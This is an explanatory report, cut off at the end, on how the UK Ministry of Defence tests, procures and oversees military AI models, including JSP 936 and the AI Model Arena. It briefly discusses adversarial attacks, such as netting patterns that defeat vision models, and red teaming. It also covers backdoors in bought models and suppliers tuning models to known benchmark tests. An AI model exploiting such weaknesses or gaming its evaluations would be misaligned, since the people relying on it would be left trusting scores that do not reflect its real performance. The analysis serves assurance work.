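The pictures also have to be independent, which is easy to get wrong with video. Suppose the 299 pictures come from ten drone flights, and the AI tends to get all the pictures from a flight right or all of them wrong because they show the same lorry in the same light. In the worst case, the testers have only ten independent trials, and ten successes support a claim that the failure rate is below about 26%, rather than below 1%.

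### When the result stops applying

The calculation applies to one model and one mix of inputs, and assumes that nobody has chosen the inputs to make the model fail. An update changes the model, so on the strictest reading each new version needs its own 299 pictures, or 3,588 a year for a supplier that updates monthly. If the developers have adjusted the model to suit the old pictures, regression tests on those pictures can't replace tests on new ones.

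A new environment changes the mix of inputs while the model stays the same. Suppose the model fails on 0.5% of pictures without snow and 20% of pictures with snow. If 2% of the test pictures contain snow, the overall failure rate is 0.89%, and the model meets its target. If the brigade then moves north, where 60% of the pictures contain snow, the rate rises to 12.2%, even though the original figure was calculated correctly.

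Engineers call this distribution shift. Besides weather and broken equipment, Ashmore and colleagues list people who change their behaviour because of the model as a cause. If drivers notice that lorries in the open get hit, they will start parking under trees, and the model's success will have made its test results out of date. Most ways of detecting a shift need many new inputs, and the patrol may have relied on wrong answers before enough have been collected. In 2018 Ashmore and Matthew Hill published a method that draws boxes around parts of the training data, which may allow software to check inputs one at a time. The survey still lists timely detection as unsolved, especially for inputs as complex as images.

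Dstl has funded research on linking test evidence to the conditions of use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) came partly from a Dstl project on safety arguments for underwater vehicles that use machine learning. Its method combines an estimate of how often different inputs will occur with evidence of how robust the model is around them, so a weakness counts for more if it affects inputs the vehicle will often meet. This improves on a single average, but somebody still has to estimate what the vehicle will encounter. The paper carries a notice that it doesn't represent the MOD's views or policy.

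An adversary causes the most serious problem because he doesn't pick inputs at random. Suppose the model fails on one picture in 10,000, and the enemy discovers that a particular pattern of netting causes the failure. If he puts that netting on every lorry, the failure rate for those lorries could approach 100%. More random testing wouldn't help much, since the netting may never appear in the test pictures. It makes more sense to ask how much effort a skilled attacker needs to find a weakness. Dstl recommends red teaming, in which people deliberately try to break the system. The result depends on the team's skill and how much time it has. If a red team finds nothing in two weeks, that is useful evidence, but no formula like the one for 299 pictures can convert it into a failure rate.

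### Recent work on language models, medics and targets

Dstl's newer public accounts give more detail about what its researchers tried than about what they measured. In July 2025, Dstl's *Large language models (LLMs) solve wargaming challenge* described a six-month study with Frazer-Nash, an engineering consultancy. The computer wargame Command: Modern Operations produces a huge amount of data about each simulated battle, and the researchers wanted to know whether a language model could help analysts understand it. They considered several technologies, including a model that ran locally rather than through an online service, with software that gave it relevant material from the game's files. They tested possible uses in two phases and built a tool to measure how accurate and reliable the answers were.

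The published conclusion is that language models can help "if used in the right way", and Frazer-Nash (2025) also saw great potential. But Dstl's account doesn't give an error rate, the number of questions or a comparison with analysts working alone. This is a pity, because a wargame is a good place to measure accuracy. The game's records show which ship was hit first, so a program could check thousands of answers to such questions. Answers about why one side lost are harder to mark. The measuring tool may be the study's most useful product for assurance, but without its results outsiders can't judge whether the title's claim to have solved the problem is justified.

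In October 2025, Dstl ran a trial with military medics in Colchester and at Brize Norton, using methods from In the Moment, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (March 2026), the researchers wanted to know whether people are more willing to hand decisions to someone or something that shares their priorities. They studied choices with no agreed right answer, such as whether to treat an injured attacker before a victim, or whether to favour a casualty from one's own side when the injuries are comparable.

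The researchers recorded each participant's priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality, with simulated mass casualties. Next, they used AI to imitate a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or clashed with them. Participants reviewed this medic's decisions and said whether they would trust the medic enough to delegate. They learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Dstl has not announced the number of participants or the findings, which it plans to use in its research on teams of people and machines.

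Hiding the AI kept participants' opinions about machines from affecting their answers. But participants may have thought they were delegating to a human colleague, and they might have answered differently if they had known it was an AI. Willingness to delegate is also a poor measure of dependability, because a medic who underestimates internal bleeding might delegate to a system that makes the same mistake. The trial could help designers predict when people will rely on a system, but other tests would have to show whether that reliance is justified.

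The third public project collected data for developing and checking software that recognises targets. The UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air*, from May 2025, describes the third in a series of trials called WINTERMUTE. Around 200 people, including Dstl scientists, military personnel and company staff, worked at Portland Harbour for five days, recording visual, infrared and radar data from ships, ground vehicles and aircraft. The United States and Australia also took part.

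The government calls this an AI trial, but it published no scores for any model. The data are still valuable because military pictures are scarce, and recording the same scene with several sensors lets developers compare the sensors. The trial has the same limitation as the ten drone flights, because five days in one harbour can produce millions of images but cover few kinds of weather and a limited number of vessels. A model that did well on all these images might still perform poorly in the Arctic.

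### Partners and money

York's best-known contribution is a method for arguing that a machine-learning component is safe. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published it in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still cites it. AMLAS has much in common with the survey with Ashmore because Paterson and Calinescu worked on both. But AMLAS is York's work, and Dstl is linked to it mainly through these researchers.

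AMLAS keeps the survey's four stages and adds two before them. The team first defines the component's role in the system and the scope of the safety argument, then works out what the component must do to keep the system safe. For the vehicle model, the danger might be that a patrol drives into an ambush because the analyst got no warning. The team could then require the model to detect any lorry within 500 metres of the road, and derive requirements for the training pictures from that. At each stage the team produces specified evidence and fits it into a pattern for the argument, which shows where the evidence belongs but not how much is enough. A reviewer can then trace the argument from the ambush to the pictures. This restores part of the chain of requirements that machine learning breaks, though the link between the pictures and what the model learned remains statistical.

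The government set up the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) in November 2024 to research attacks. LASR (2024) announced £8.2 million from the government's Integrated Security Fund. The size of Dstl's role is unclear. Government Technology's *New Laboratory for AI Security Research* lists Dstl as a partner, but the University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research* omits it from its list. Both list the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, which is to deliver research for the laboratory and run programmes with other universities, according to LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*.

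LASR's research subjects are well chosen. Its *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* lists the supply chain for AI, the security of AI agents, and the computers and networks that AI runs on. Supply chains matter to the MOD because a backdoor in a model trained elsewhere could end up in a military product. But LASR has been slow to post results on its site. In May 2026, the research opportunities section of its home page still had placeholder Latin text. Its university partners may well publish their findings elsewhere.

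Dstl also helped make the AI ethics cards used in MOD training. One of them, *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, presents an argument by the scholars Heather Roff and David Danks. They think predictable behaviour can be enough for trust in a simple tool, but people working with an adaptive system need to understand its values and dispositions, much as they would a colleague's. Their remedies include better training and continuous evaluation. The card includes the question "How much trust is enough?" but gives no amount or test for deciding. The cards' makers intend them to start discussions in project teams and state that they don't replace an ethical risk assessment.

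Little of the public money can be traced to assurance. The £8.2 million was for the whole laboratory, and the launch announcements did not specify Dstl's share. In February 2026, Pathfinder International's *Dstl and EPSRC partnership funds AI and doctoral research for defence* reported that Dstl and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) were jointly funding AI for intelligence analysis and doctoral training. Such research may give analysts better tools without improving how those tools are tested.

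### What outsiders can and cannot see

Dstl (2025) lists all its published research, most of it in open-access, peer-reviewed publications. The list covers everything Dstl works on, and the 2025 highlights began with a paper on gels and a review of research on explosives.

Readers can't work out from the list what share of the AI research remains secret, because the total isn't public. The nearest public figure is in the Ministry of Defence's *Annual statement on research integrity 2025 2026*, which counts more than 470 research outputs that went through documented internal review in the year. That figure covers the whole ministry and isn't a count of AI studies.

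Some of the secrecy is unavoidable. If Dstl found a netting pattern that hid launchers from a British model, publishing it would help the enemy more than anyone else. The most serious failures are therefore among the results least likely to become public, so outsiders can assess Dstl's methods much better than how British systems perform when tested with them.

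## How does the MOD test models that it buys?

The MOD has started to test suppliers' models side by side in a programme called the AI Model Arena. Its *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) requires the same level of confidence in AI from outside as in AI made within the ministry or for it. An MOD team that builds its own model can show an assessor the training pictures, the failed experiments and the model itself, but a company selling a finished model may refuse to show any of them, because they are trade secrets or because parts of the model came from another firm. The Arena provides some of this missing evidence, and the rest depends on what suppliers agree to in their contracts.

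### What the directive asks of suppliers

Suppose the MOD buys the model that finds lorries in drone pictures. (The figures in this example are again invented.) The supplier keeps the model on its own computers. The MOD sends in pictures and gets the answers back through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another.

The MOD can still run the test of 299 pictures, because that needs only inputs and outputs. But it can't check whether some of those pictures were in the training data, which would make the score too high. Without access to the neural network, it can't measure how much of the network the tests exercised. It also can't be sure that the model it is using today is the one it tested in March.

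When MOD teams buy a model, the directive requires them to make suppliers show that they are competent, which for a safety-related model means having the right people, processes and experience. A supplier that uses commercial or open-source components must give compelling reasons why these haven't undermined confidence in the product. The duty to record where data came from also covers third-party data, partly to rule out vulnerabilities that an adversary has planted. Before anyone reuses an existing model, the person who owns the risk must have enough information about the model's known errors and operational design domain (ODD) to understand that risk.

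The wording on access is weaker. Contracts "should consider" support throughout the system's life, including access to data, algorithms and models, and should make clear who owns them and the tests. A team could consider access, fail to get it, sign anyway, and still have to reach the same level of confidence. The Ministry of Defence partly anticipates this, warning that teams may need their own extra assurance capabilities where evidence falls short. For the vehicle model, that could mean photographing and labelling 2,000 lorries that the supplier has never seen. New pictures are a good way to check a doubtful score, but they can't show who labelled the training data or whether the supplier had the right to use it.

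### How the AI Model Arena works

The Arena grew out of a Royal Navy project with Advai, a London company that tests AI, and the Accelerated Capability Environment, a Home Office unit that works on data problems for public bodies. That project was the MOD's first independent side-by-side test of models from several suppliers, according to its November 2025 announcement, *Launching the AI Model Arena*. The Defence AI Centre (DAIC) then developed the Arena with Advai and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, and aimed to open it in March 2026.

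*The AI Model Arena* (Fawcett, 2025), written on Advai's behalf, explains how the testing works. A military customer describes a need, such as detecting objects or retrieving information, and Advai works with the customer to design tests for it. Suppliers submit trained models through a common API, and every model goes through the same tests. The results appear on a secure dashboard with live leaderboards.

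The MOD expects to assess up to 100 models at once and to give suppliers feedback so that they can improve. It then reduces the number of models in phases, and the strongest move on to its schemes for developing and scaling new technology, where procurement teams can investigate them further. More comprehensive tests follow before deployment.

The MOD scores models on performance, reliability, robustness and security. For the vehicle model, performance would include the share of lorries it finds. Fawcett defines the other three by whether a model behaves consistently. Reliability covers normal conditions, robustness covers edge conditions, and security covers attempts to deceive or disrupt the model. Fawcett's main list leaves out performance, although it appears elsewhere in the article. Performance needs its own score because a model could consistently miss every lorry under a tree, whether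 in sunshine, in rain or under attack.

These scores cover only part of what the directive requires. The MOD bases the tests on requirements such as JSP 936, but a test of outputs can't establish where the training data came from or whether the supplier is competent to maintain the model. The MOD also expects the Arena's approach to "ultimately deliver the same insight as more intensive review techniques" in much less time, which seems too optimistic. A test on a central platform won't reveal that an analyst stops looking at the alerts by the second day, or that the model performs worse on the drone's smaller chip. When teams have tested a model on something other than the final system, the directive requires them to analyse and mitigate the differences, so the later tests are still necessary.

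### What has happened since the launch

The Arena went live in March 2026, according to *AI in defence*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The best public evidence of its use is the Ministry of Defence's *UK4 Notice* of 3 September 2026, which invited suppliers to compete on detecting military objects. The winners' software would go into autonomous drones operating over land in a swarm.

The sponsor is the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (Taskforce RAID), which reports to the Chief of the Defence Staff. The Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* gives the taskforce's allocation as £100 million. City AM's *UK defence chief* reported in June 2026 that the taskforce would also receive powers to bypass traditional procurement. The directive's supplier rules cover any AI that the MOD acquires externally, so the same standard of evidence applies to faster purchases.

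The competition has three stages, with indicative dates:

| Stage | Dates | What suppliers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 September to 11 October 2026 | Show how their models perform on a set detection task |
| 2 | 14 to 30 October 2026 | Work with military users and increasingly representative data |
| 3 | Early 2027 | Develop models rapidly and show that they are suitable for continued joint work |

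The MOD will judge suppliers on how their models perform as well as on their written proposals, which is better than choosing the best-written bid. However, 11 October was a Sunday, so the timetable left two working days to decide who entered Stage 2. That is enough time if a program does the scoring, but it leaves little time to find out why a model failed.

This use also demands more of a model than prompting an analyst does. The MOD intends to add "multiple layers of decision-making behaviour" to the swarm later. If one drone mistakes a tractor for a lorry and passes this on, the others may act on the error before anyone looks at the picture. A Stage 1 detection score can't measure that risk, so the MOD would have to test the drones together.

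The MOD does not appear to have published any scores, pass marks or rankings from the Arena. It is justified in keeping a particular model's weaknesses secret, but it could more safely publish how many models entered, how many met a minimum standard, and whether the models that did well in the Arena also did well in later field trials. The comparison with field trials would be the most informative, because the Arena is useful only if its scores predict performance elsewhere.

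### What a place on the leaderboard is worth

Comparing many models creates a statistical problem that doesn't arise with a single one. Suppose 100 suppliers each submit a vehicle model, and all the models are equally good, with a true detection rate of 90%. In a test with 1,000 lorries, luck alone would spread out their scores, and the top model would find about 923. Its supplier would lead the table with 92%, but on 1,000 new lorries the model would probably drop back to about 90%. (This calculation assumes that the models make their mistakes independently. In practice, some pictures are difficult for almost every model, so luck would matter somewhat less.)

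The MOD can correct for this by testing the finalists again on new pictures. It could do this in Stage 2 of the drone competition, as long as it scores them on pictures that suppliers have not been working with.

Feedback makes the problem worse, because suppliers can adjust their models to the test pictures and resubmit them. Fawcett criticises traditional benchmarks because developers can train models to do well on known tests, and argues that the Arena avoids this by using realistic scenarios with changing conditions, incomplete data and attempts at deception. Varied scenarios are harder to exploit than a fixed set of clear pictures, but they gradually become known tests too if every model faces the same ones and suppliers learn how they did. Neither Fawcett nor the MOD mentions reserving separate pictures for a final check.

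A ranking also doesn't show whether the top model is good enough. If the best of 100 models misses one missile launcher in five, the MOD may still have to reject it. To decide, the MOD needs to set a minimum standard before seeing the results.

Advai benefits if the Arena looks successful, whichever supplier wins, because it also sells its testing elsewhere. Fawcett claims that the Arena can evaluate up to 20 times more models than a traditional pilot, in half the time and at lower cost, but gives no data to support this. The comparison is also a little unfair to pilots, which can show how a system works with real users and equipment. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, uses Advai as its technical partner for trials of AI in banks and other firms, and DSEI Gateway News' *UK to launch AI Model Arena to support suppliers* (2025) mentions a partnership with the AI Safety Institute, as AISI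 was then called. This experience counts in Advai's favour, but given its commercial interest, someone else should check whether the Arena's rankings match how the models perform in the field.

### Documenting a supplier's evidence

Evidence that testing can't produce has to come from the supplier. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) proposes a way to collect and judge it. Powell and Oswald wrote the paper for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, after interviews with 28 people from government, industry and universities and a workshop with 11 industry representatives. Their proposal is for UK national security bodies in general, and the MOD doesn't have to follow it.

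Its central part is a system card, a standard document about one AI system. The card has sections on the mission and the law, the supply chain, performance and security, ethics, and matters that need updating over time. Ideally, the supplier and the customer complete it together. For the vehicle model, the supplier might record who took and labelled the training pictures, and the MOD would add the intended use and its own test results. A customer that has no relationship with the supplier must gather all the evidence itself.

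Without further rules, a supplier could write only "extensively tested" in the performance box. Powell and Oswald therefore want national security bodies to issue guidance on what counts as strong evidence, with a list of approved methods such as technical standards, impact assessments and red teaming. Reviewers with technical, legal and ethical skills would then examine the completed card. This requires investment, because government bodies often know less about the products than the companies selling them.

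The final part of the proposal is contract clauses that oblige suppliers to be open about their systems. Suppliers may not share enough information voluntarily, since they often have a lot of bargaining power and worry about copyright and intellectual property. One interviewee called the origin of data the "biggest issue" for AI from third parties. It would help buyers to ask for this information before they sign, because the supplier could still lose the sale.

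Powell and Oswald treat the completed card as the assurance case, but a collection of evidence isn't necessarily an argument. The card might record that the vehicle model found 930 lorries out of 1,000, and elsewhere that all the training pictures came from temperate farmland. Someone still has to work out whether the 930 figure is relevant to a brigade going to Norway. The researchers tested their framework only on hypothetical cases and recommended trials on real ones.

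CSIS reports that teams across UK defence now use a similar document, a model card from the DAIC, along with a risk assessment process and guidance on assurance questions. But the cards don't describe products in shared categories, so buyers have difficulty comparing products. CSIS recommends a shared set of categories that would also cover how much authority a system has and how it changes people's decisions.

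### Why contracts don't yet secure monitoring and re-testing

A good card and a high Arena score describe a model at the time of purchase. The MOD needs the supplier's cooperation for years afterwards to keep that evidence current. According to CSIS, the directive's rules on monitoring and continuing assurance have not yet become concrete contract terms.

One reason is that the MOD's standard contract conditions were written for patents, designs and technical documents, not for training data, model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or the settings needed to run a model. Another is that AI specialists had limited influence on decisions about what to buy, as Parliament's Defence Committee found in 2025. Speed may add to the difficulty. Contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award, but since April 2026 software and AI have gone through a three-month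 fast track. That is probably too little time to draft a new clause on retraining, though it is enough to insert a standard one.

The JSP 936 directive says only that access to weights and training data should be considered in contracts, so CSIS goes slightly too far in saying that it gives the MOD a "right of access". But CSIS is right that even a contractual right is of little use if the supplier goes bankrupt or refuses to comply. It recommends that a neutral third party hold copies of the data, weights and settings, and that suppliers give a minimum period of notice before withdrawing or materially changing their service. Suppliers of larger systems would also have to disclose which other companies' models those systems contain and in which countries they run.

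CSIS wants contracts to provide a dedicated budget for monitoring, set the conditions that prompt a decision on retraining, and name the person who decides. For the vehicle model, the contract might require analysts to check a random sample of pictures each month, containing 200 lorries in total, and require a decision on retraining if the model finds fewer than 180 of them. If the model's true detection rate stays at 93%, there is about a 4% chance of a false alarm each month. If the rate drops to 88%, each check has about a three in four chance of catching the drop. With only 50 lorries and the same 90% threshold, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 13%. More reliable monitoring therefore requires paying people to label more pictures, so a contract that mentions monitoring without funding it may achieve little.

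Updates need their own rules because full re-testing can take longer than the interval between new versions. CSIS suggests a quicker route for routine changes, such as retraining on fresh data from the same kind of operation, and full scrutiny for a new design or environment. The distinction is sensible, but even routine retraining can cause catastrophic forgetting, so the quick route would still need regression tests.

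CSIS also proposes making the Arena permanent, with protected funding and a published plan that suppliers can prepare for. It found no defined route for the Arena's evidence to reach the people who monitor a system after purchase. Under the proposal, the Arena's results would go into each system's model card and provide a baseline for monitoring. If the vehicle model's performance in service fell too far below its Arena score, the MOD would test it again.

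In October 2025, before CSIS published its analysis, an MP asked about requiring transparency, testing and accountability in private contracts for military AI. The defence minister Luke Pollard replied by pointing to JSP 936 and its rule that AI from outside the MOD must meet the same standard (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2025). His reply doesn't address CSIS's main concern that the directive's standards aren't written into the contracts.

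It isn't clear which contracts should contain new clauses. According to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026), Pollard told Parliament in January 2026 that the MOD had awarded two AI contracts since July 2024, but that many others contained some AI. A clause that applied only to contracts classified as AI wouldn't cover a maintenance contract whose software uses a model to predict when engines will fail. Teaching all procurement officers to recognise AI in ordinary products, as CSIS proposes, would help them identify such contracts.

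The government has made more visible progress on avoiding dependence on one supplier, which the MOD's leaders promised in their June 2026 letter. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced a £3.1 million contract on 2 December with the British company Arondite to let the armed forces swap models from different suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. This would make it easier to drop a supplier that refuses to provide evidence. But a replacement model has its own weaknesses and needs its own tests, even if it is quick to connect.

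### When the supplier limits the use

Suppliers may also restrict how the armed forces use a model. Hogan Lovells gives the example of a fictional tool, Raven Assist, that sorts sensor data for analysts. Its terms forbid using it to select or guide lethal force, and the supplier can suspend the service if the customer breaks them. A contractor then connects the tool to another system, and Raven Assist's output becomes one of several inputs used to decide where to send a drone. The customer argues that a human made the decision, while the supplier thinks this use is too close to targeting.

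Assurance depends largely on who can see how people use the tool and who can turn it off. The supplier needs usage logs to enforce its limits on use, and the MOD needs them to check that the tool is still within its ODD. On a classified network, the supplier may not be allowed to read these logs. The system can also fail because the supplier suspends the service, so the MOD should test what happens to the analysts' work when Raven Assist suddenly stops.

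Hogan Lovells recommend backing important limits with technical controls, such as access permissions, and using the Arena to explore likely boundaries early. Those controls should be on during the tests. If a supplier submits a model without them and later delivers one that refuses certain requests, the MOD will have tested a different product from the one its analysts use.

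## Is the UK directive being followed?

The MOD has appointed the senior officers that its directive, JSP 936, calls for, but it has published very little evidence of whether project teams carry out the required tests and assessments. The best public source is *Laying the Groundwork*, an October 2025 report in which the MOD summarised statements from its Responsible AI Senior Officers (RAISOs). The report doesn't reveal how many AI systems the MOD has, how many have had an ethical risk assessment, or whether anyone has ever acted on the duty to halt.

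### What the senior officers reported

By October 2025, 17 organisations had a RAISO. They include the Army, the Navy and the Air Force, as well as the UK Hydrographic Office, the MOD's police and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters.

These officers make sure that their organisation has the right processes and training, and a way to escalate serious risks. They don't test or certify systems. For the model that finds lorries in drone pictures, the Army's RAISO would check that the Army has a process for repeating old tests after an update, but the project team would have to run those tests. An appointment therefore shows that someone is responsible for compliance, but it is little evidence of the state of any particular system.

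The MOD describes most of its progress without numbers. Over half of the organisations have introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, which could mean as few as nine out of 17. A "minority" don't use AI yet, which could mean as many as eight. Readers can't tell from the published report whether the organisations without training are the ones without AI, which would be little cause for worry, or whether several are using AI without having given their staff any guidance on its ethics.

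The most reassuring claim is that each organisation's level of governance matches its level of AI activity. This is hard to reconcile with the biggest problem the MOD found across all the statements, a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. Both could be true if organisations held back AI projects until they had enough people to assure them, but the MOD also describes growing demand for AI and "pockets of accelerated AI development".

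The ministry calls its implementation of responsible AI "formative" and admits it hasn't finished turning the policy into practical guidance for particular uses. Some RAISOs rely on experts who do this work alongside their main jobs. Organisations also said they urgently need more consistent contract terms, which fits the CSIS finding that suppliers' contracts don't yet include the directive's monitoring requirements.

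The report contains few examples from the services. The Army wants governance that isn't "overly bureaucratic", and Defence Equipment and Support, which buys the forces' equipment, warns against underestimating the challenge. The MOD recommends appointing Responsible AI Officers at working level, who would pass on guidance and report AI incidents much as safety officers report accidents. It says early examples have succeeded but doesn't identify them. It names no AI system that a team changed, delayed or abandoned because of the directive.

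| What the MOD reported | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| 17 organisations have a RAISO | The list of organisations, but not what the officers have done |
| Over half have AI ethics guidance and training | The public set of AI ethics cards, but not how many staff have had training |
| Most have a strong understanding of where they use AI | Nothing, because there is no list or count of systems |
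| Risk management is appropriate to the ethical risks | Nothing, because there are no ratings or assessments |
| Auditable evidence supports the yearly statements | Nothing, because the report contains neither the statements nor the evidence |

The MOD doesn't say whether an auditor has checked this evidence. The statements are also self-assessments, since the officers who submit them are accountable for compliance.

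Outsiders can see the ministry following one small rule, the directive's duty to label AI use. The report ends with a note disclosing that humans wrote it and used AI for spell checks and summaries. But Thomas reported that the MOD doesn't centrally track the use of AI in its policy documents, so nobody can easily count the documents that lack a required note.

The MOD could publish more without helping an enemy. Suppose it announced that it had 240 AI systems, that 205 had an up-to-date risk assessment, and that staff had suspended three during the year. (These figures are invented.) Readers would learn that 35 systems lacked an up-to-date assessment, but not which ones or what weaknesses they had. Counts for a small organisation might reveal a secret project, so the ministry would have to combine them across defence. It would also need a reliable list of its systems, which may be harder.

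### What the handbook adds

The *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, the 2026 guide from the Defence AI Centre (DAIC), covers an AI system's life cycle, as Whittaker describes. It divides the people involved into business, technical and user groups, and stresses that all three need a say so that testing covers military use as well as technical performance.

Its main documents are model cards and system cards. A model card is a short record of a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations, which the team keeps up to date. For the lorry model, it might record that the model found 930 of 1,000 lorries in daylight, often mistakes hay trailers for lorries, and has never been trained on images of snow. A system card covers the whole system and its surroundings, such as the drone's camera, the smaller chip on board and the analyst who reads the alerts. Teams need both because the same model can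 be safe in one system and dangerous in another. If the Army used the lorry model in a reconnaissance drone and in a camera at a depot gate, it would need one model card and two system cards, and someone would have to check all three after any retraining.

The handbook also sets out how to escalate a problem from the development team to the project's Senior Responsible Officer, the RAISO and the wider organisation. Suppose a developer finds that the model detects only 70% of lorries at dusk, and the project's leaders want to use it at dusk anyway. The handbook should help the developer find the right person to tell, but it is less clear whether 70% is bad enough to escalate, because the directive leaves each team to set its own performance targets.

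Suppliers don't have to appoint a RAISO, but Whittaker expects many to have someone in a similar role who can deal with the MOD's assurance process.

The cards could make compliance much easier to check. An auditor could pick 20 systems at random and see whether each has a complete card that describes the version now in service. If all 20 did, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that at least 86% of the ministry's systems had such a card. The MOD could publish that result without naming any system. The audit would check the paperwork and not the quality of the AI, because an accurate card can still describe a poor model.

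### What a close reading of the directive can find

In *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026), Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow looked for practical difficulties with the directive. They did this through a "structured interpretive review", working through the requirements in Part 1 and interpreting what each would involve. They grouped the difficulties into eight areas. According to *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, PulseAugur's machine-written summary of the paper, these include the adequacy of evidence and argument, the management of evidence, interaction between people and AI, and ethics.

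Managing evidence can be hard even for a well-run team. If a supplier updates its model every month, the team has to make sure nobody uses March's results to justify April's version.

A close reading is a good way to find vague or missing instructions. For example, one team could take monitoring at an "appropriate" rate to mean weekly checks, while another could take it to mean yearly ones. But a close reading can't show what teams actually do. They might all check monthly, or most might not check at all. Researchers would need project records or interviews with the teams to find out. The eight areas are therefore places where compliance is likely to be difficult, not evidence that it has failed.

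Cockburn and Farrow conclude that the directive provides a foundation for governance but that the MOD needs better methods, guidance and organisational capabilities to apply it. The RAISOs' statements support this conclusion on guidance and skills. Together they are somewhat stronger evidence than either alone, because Cockburn and Farrow worked from reading the rules, while the statements come from the organisations that have to follow them.

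### Who is available to do the work

If the MOD lacks qualified staff, it could pay outside companies to assure its systems. Karner and colleagues, from the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre CETaS and Imperial College London, studied how well the market for these services works. They reviewed government guidance and public information, and interviewed officials and companies between August and October 2025.

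Their interviewees thought defence had "pockets of excellence" in assessing safety and performance in general, but described its assurance of AI as "nascent" and "not mature". Intelligence organisations seemed further ahead. They adopted AI early, when few outside companies offered assurance, so they built their own staff and methods. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has released a tool, Bailo, that stores models with their model cards. Each card goes through a technical review and a policy review. The MOD is much larger than the intelligence agencies, which makes it harder to get everyone to work in the same way.

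The sample is small for such a broad subject. The 15 interviews covered national security, defence, policing and industry, and the descriptions of defence's AI assurance as immature come from two interviews and a focus group. One of those interviews, on 4 September 2025, is also the source of the "pockets of excellence" remark and the complaint that colleagues see assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem". The interviewees may well be right, particularly as the RAISOs report the same skills shortage, but the study can't show how common these attitudes are.

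Interviewees found the directive useful for "anchoring and orientating" discussions about assurance with the MOD and the Army, but they wanted more detail. Some parts of the defence and security sector haven't worked out their levels of risk well enough to know how much assurance each system needs.

Outside help is in demand because staff and money are short and because people want a check independent of the supplier. Several interviewees called outside assurance "critical" for defence. The MOD already relies on outsiders to test other equipment, and the company QinetiQ runs tests at 16 MOD sites.

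There is no certification scheme for companies that provide AI assurance, so buyers without expertise have to judge whether they are hiring a competent expert. Companies given only general instructions to make AI "safe" or "responsible" don't know what standard to assess a system against. Short contracts also discourage them from investing in defence work. Interviewees also thought that too many providers focus on the most advanced AI when the sector needs help with a wider range of systems. Some people in defence and security see no need for assurance because they assume that any system the government has bought must already have been through it.

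One interviewee suggested that the government should set the criteria and thresholds, contractors should assure systems against them, and the government should then validate the results with its own or independent testers. This division of labour is attractive because a few government experts could oversee many projects. But the MOD would first have to write the thresholds that its directive leaves out.

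Karner and colleagues favour certifying assurance providers and training the officials who hire them. They wanted to help the market grow, so it isn't surprising that they see a large role for private companies. But the MOD's own officers say they are short of people, which is a separate reason to use some outside help.

### Scrutiny from outside the ministry

The MOD's AI Ethics Advisory Panel has members from defence, universities, industry and civil society, including critics. The ministry set it up in 2021, and it had met ten times by October 2025, or roughly two or three times a year. It helped write the ethical principles and has reviewed draft policies and some real cases. The panel can tell the MOD that a policy is unclear, but it meets too rarely to check whether every project complies. The ministry's summary of the panel's work doesn't mention any advice that officials rejected.

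Two parliamentary committees have reported on military AI, but both took their evidence before the MOD published the directive. In December 2023, the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems urged the government to "proceed with caution", Computer Weekly reported. The *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* answers the committee's 36 conclusions and recommendations under four themes: general principles, ethics and law, safeguards against risk, and the resources needed to adopt AI.

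The MOD doesn't assess the wider effects of AI in the 2025 RAISO report. It refers readers to the UK government's full reply, *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), for more about its understanding of harms, including harm to civilians. That reply dates from February 2024, nine months before the directive, so it can't show whether teams have since assessed the effects on civilians as the directive requires.

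The House of Commons Defence Committee worried instead that the MOD was adopting AI too slowly. *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) describes a "say-do gap" between ministers' speeches about AI and what the ministry did. The committee deliberately left questions of ethics and safety to the Lords. It based its report on 22 written submissions and on hearings in February and March 2024.

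The 2022 Defence AI Strategy is a useful precedent for the directive. It told every main part of the MOD to respond within six months, either with its own AI plan or by covering AI prominently in other plans. Two and a half years later, the committee couldn't tell which parts had responded. Only the Army had published a full AI strategy, and the Navy had written a roadmap but kept it private. The MOD told MPs that the plans were "maturing rapidly" but gave no details. Other organisations may have done what the strategy asked without publishing anything, and the same could now be true of the directive. Both applied to the whole of defence, and the MOD gave Parliament no easy way to see who had followed them.

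The committee also thought responsibility for AI was spread too thinly. A one-star officer, equivalent to an Army brigadier, ran the DAIC and had limited influence over the rest of defence. The committee therefore wanted the Chief of the Defence Staff to lead the transformation of the armed forces, including their use of AI.

The government formally responded in April 2025, in the Defence Committee's *3rd Special Report* (2025). Some later decisions fit the committee's advice. The Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce reports to the Chief of the Defence Staff. The MOD's leaders also promised in their June 2026 letter to teach officers more about leading operations that use AI. These changes should help the MOD adopt AI faster, but they don't let anyone outside it see more of how it assures AI.

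The committee's inquiry closed in September 2025, a month before the RAISO report came out. A new inquiry could ask several RAISOs to explain their statements, in private where necessary, and compare those statements with the records of a few projects. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, argues that secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards put human control in doubt. The new inquiry would also help to test this criticism, because the secrecy currently makes it difficult to confirm or refute the complaints about contractors and safeguards.

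### The overdue review and the missing budget

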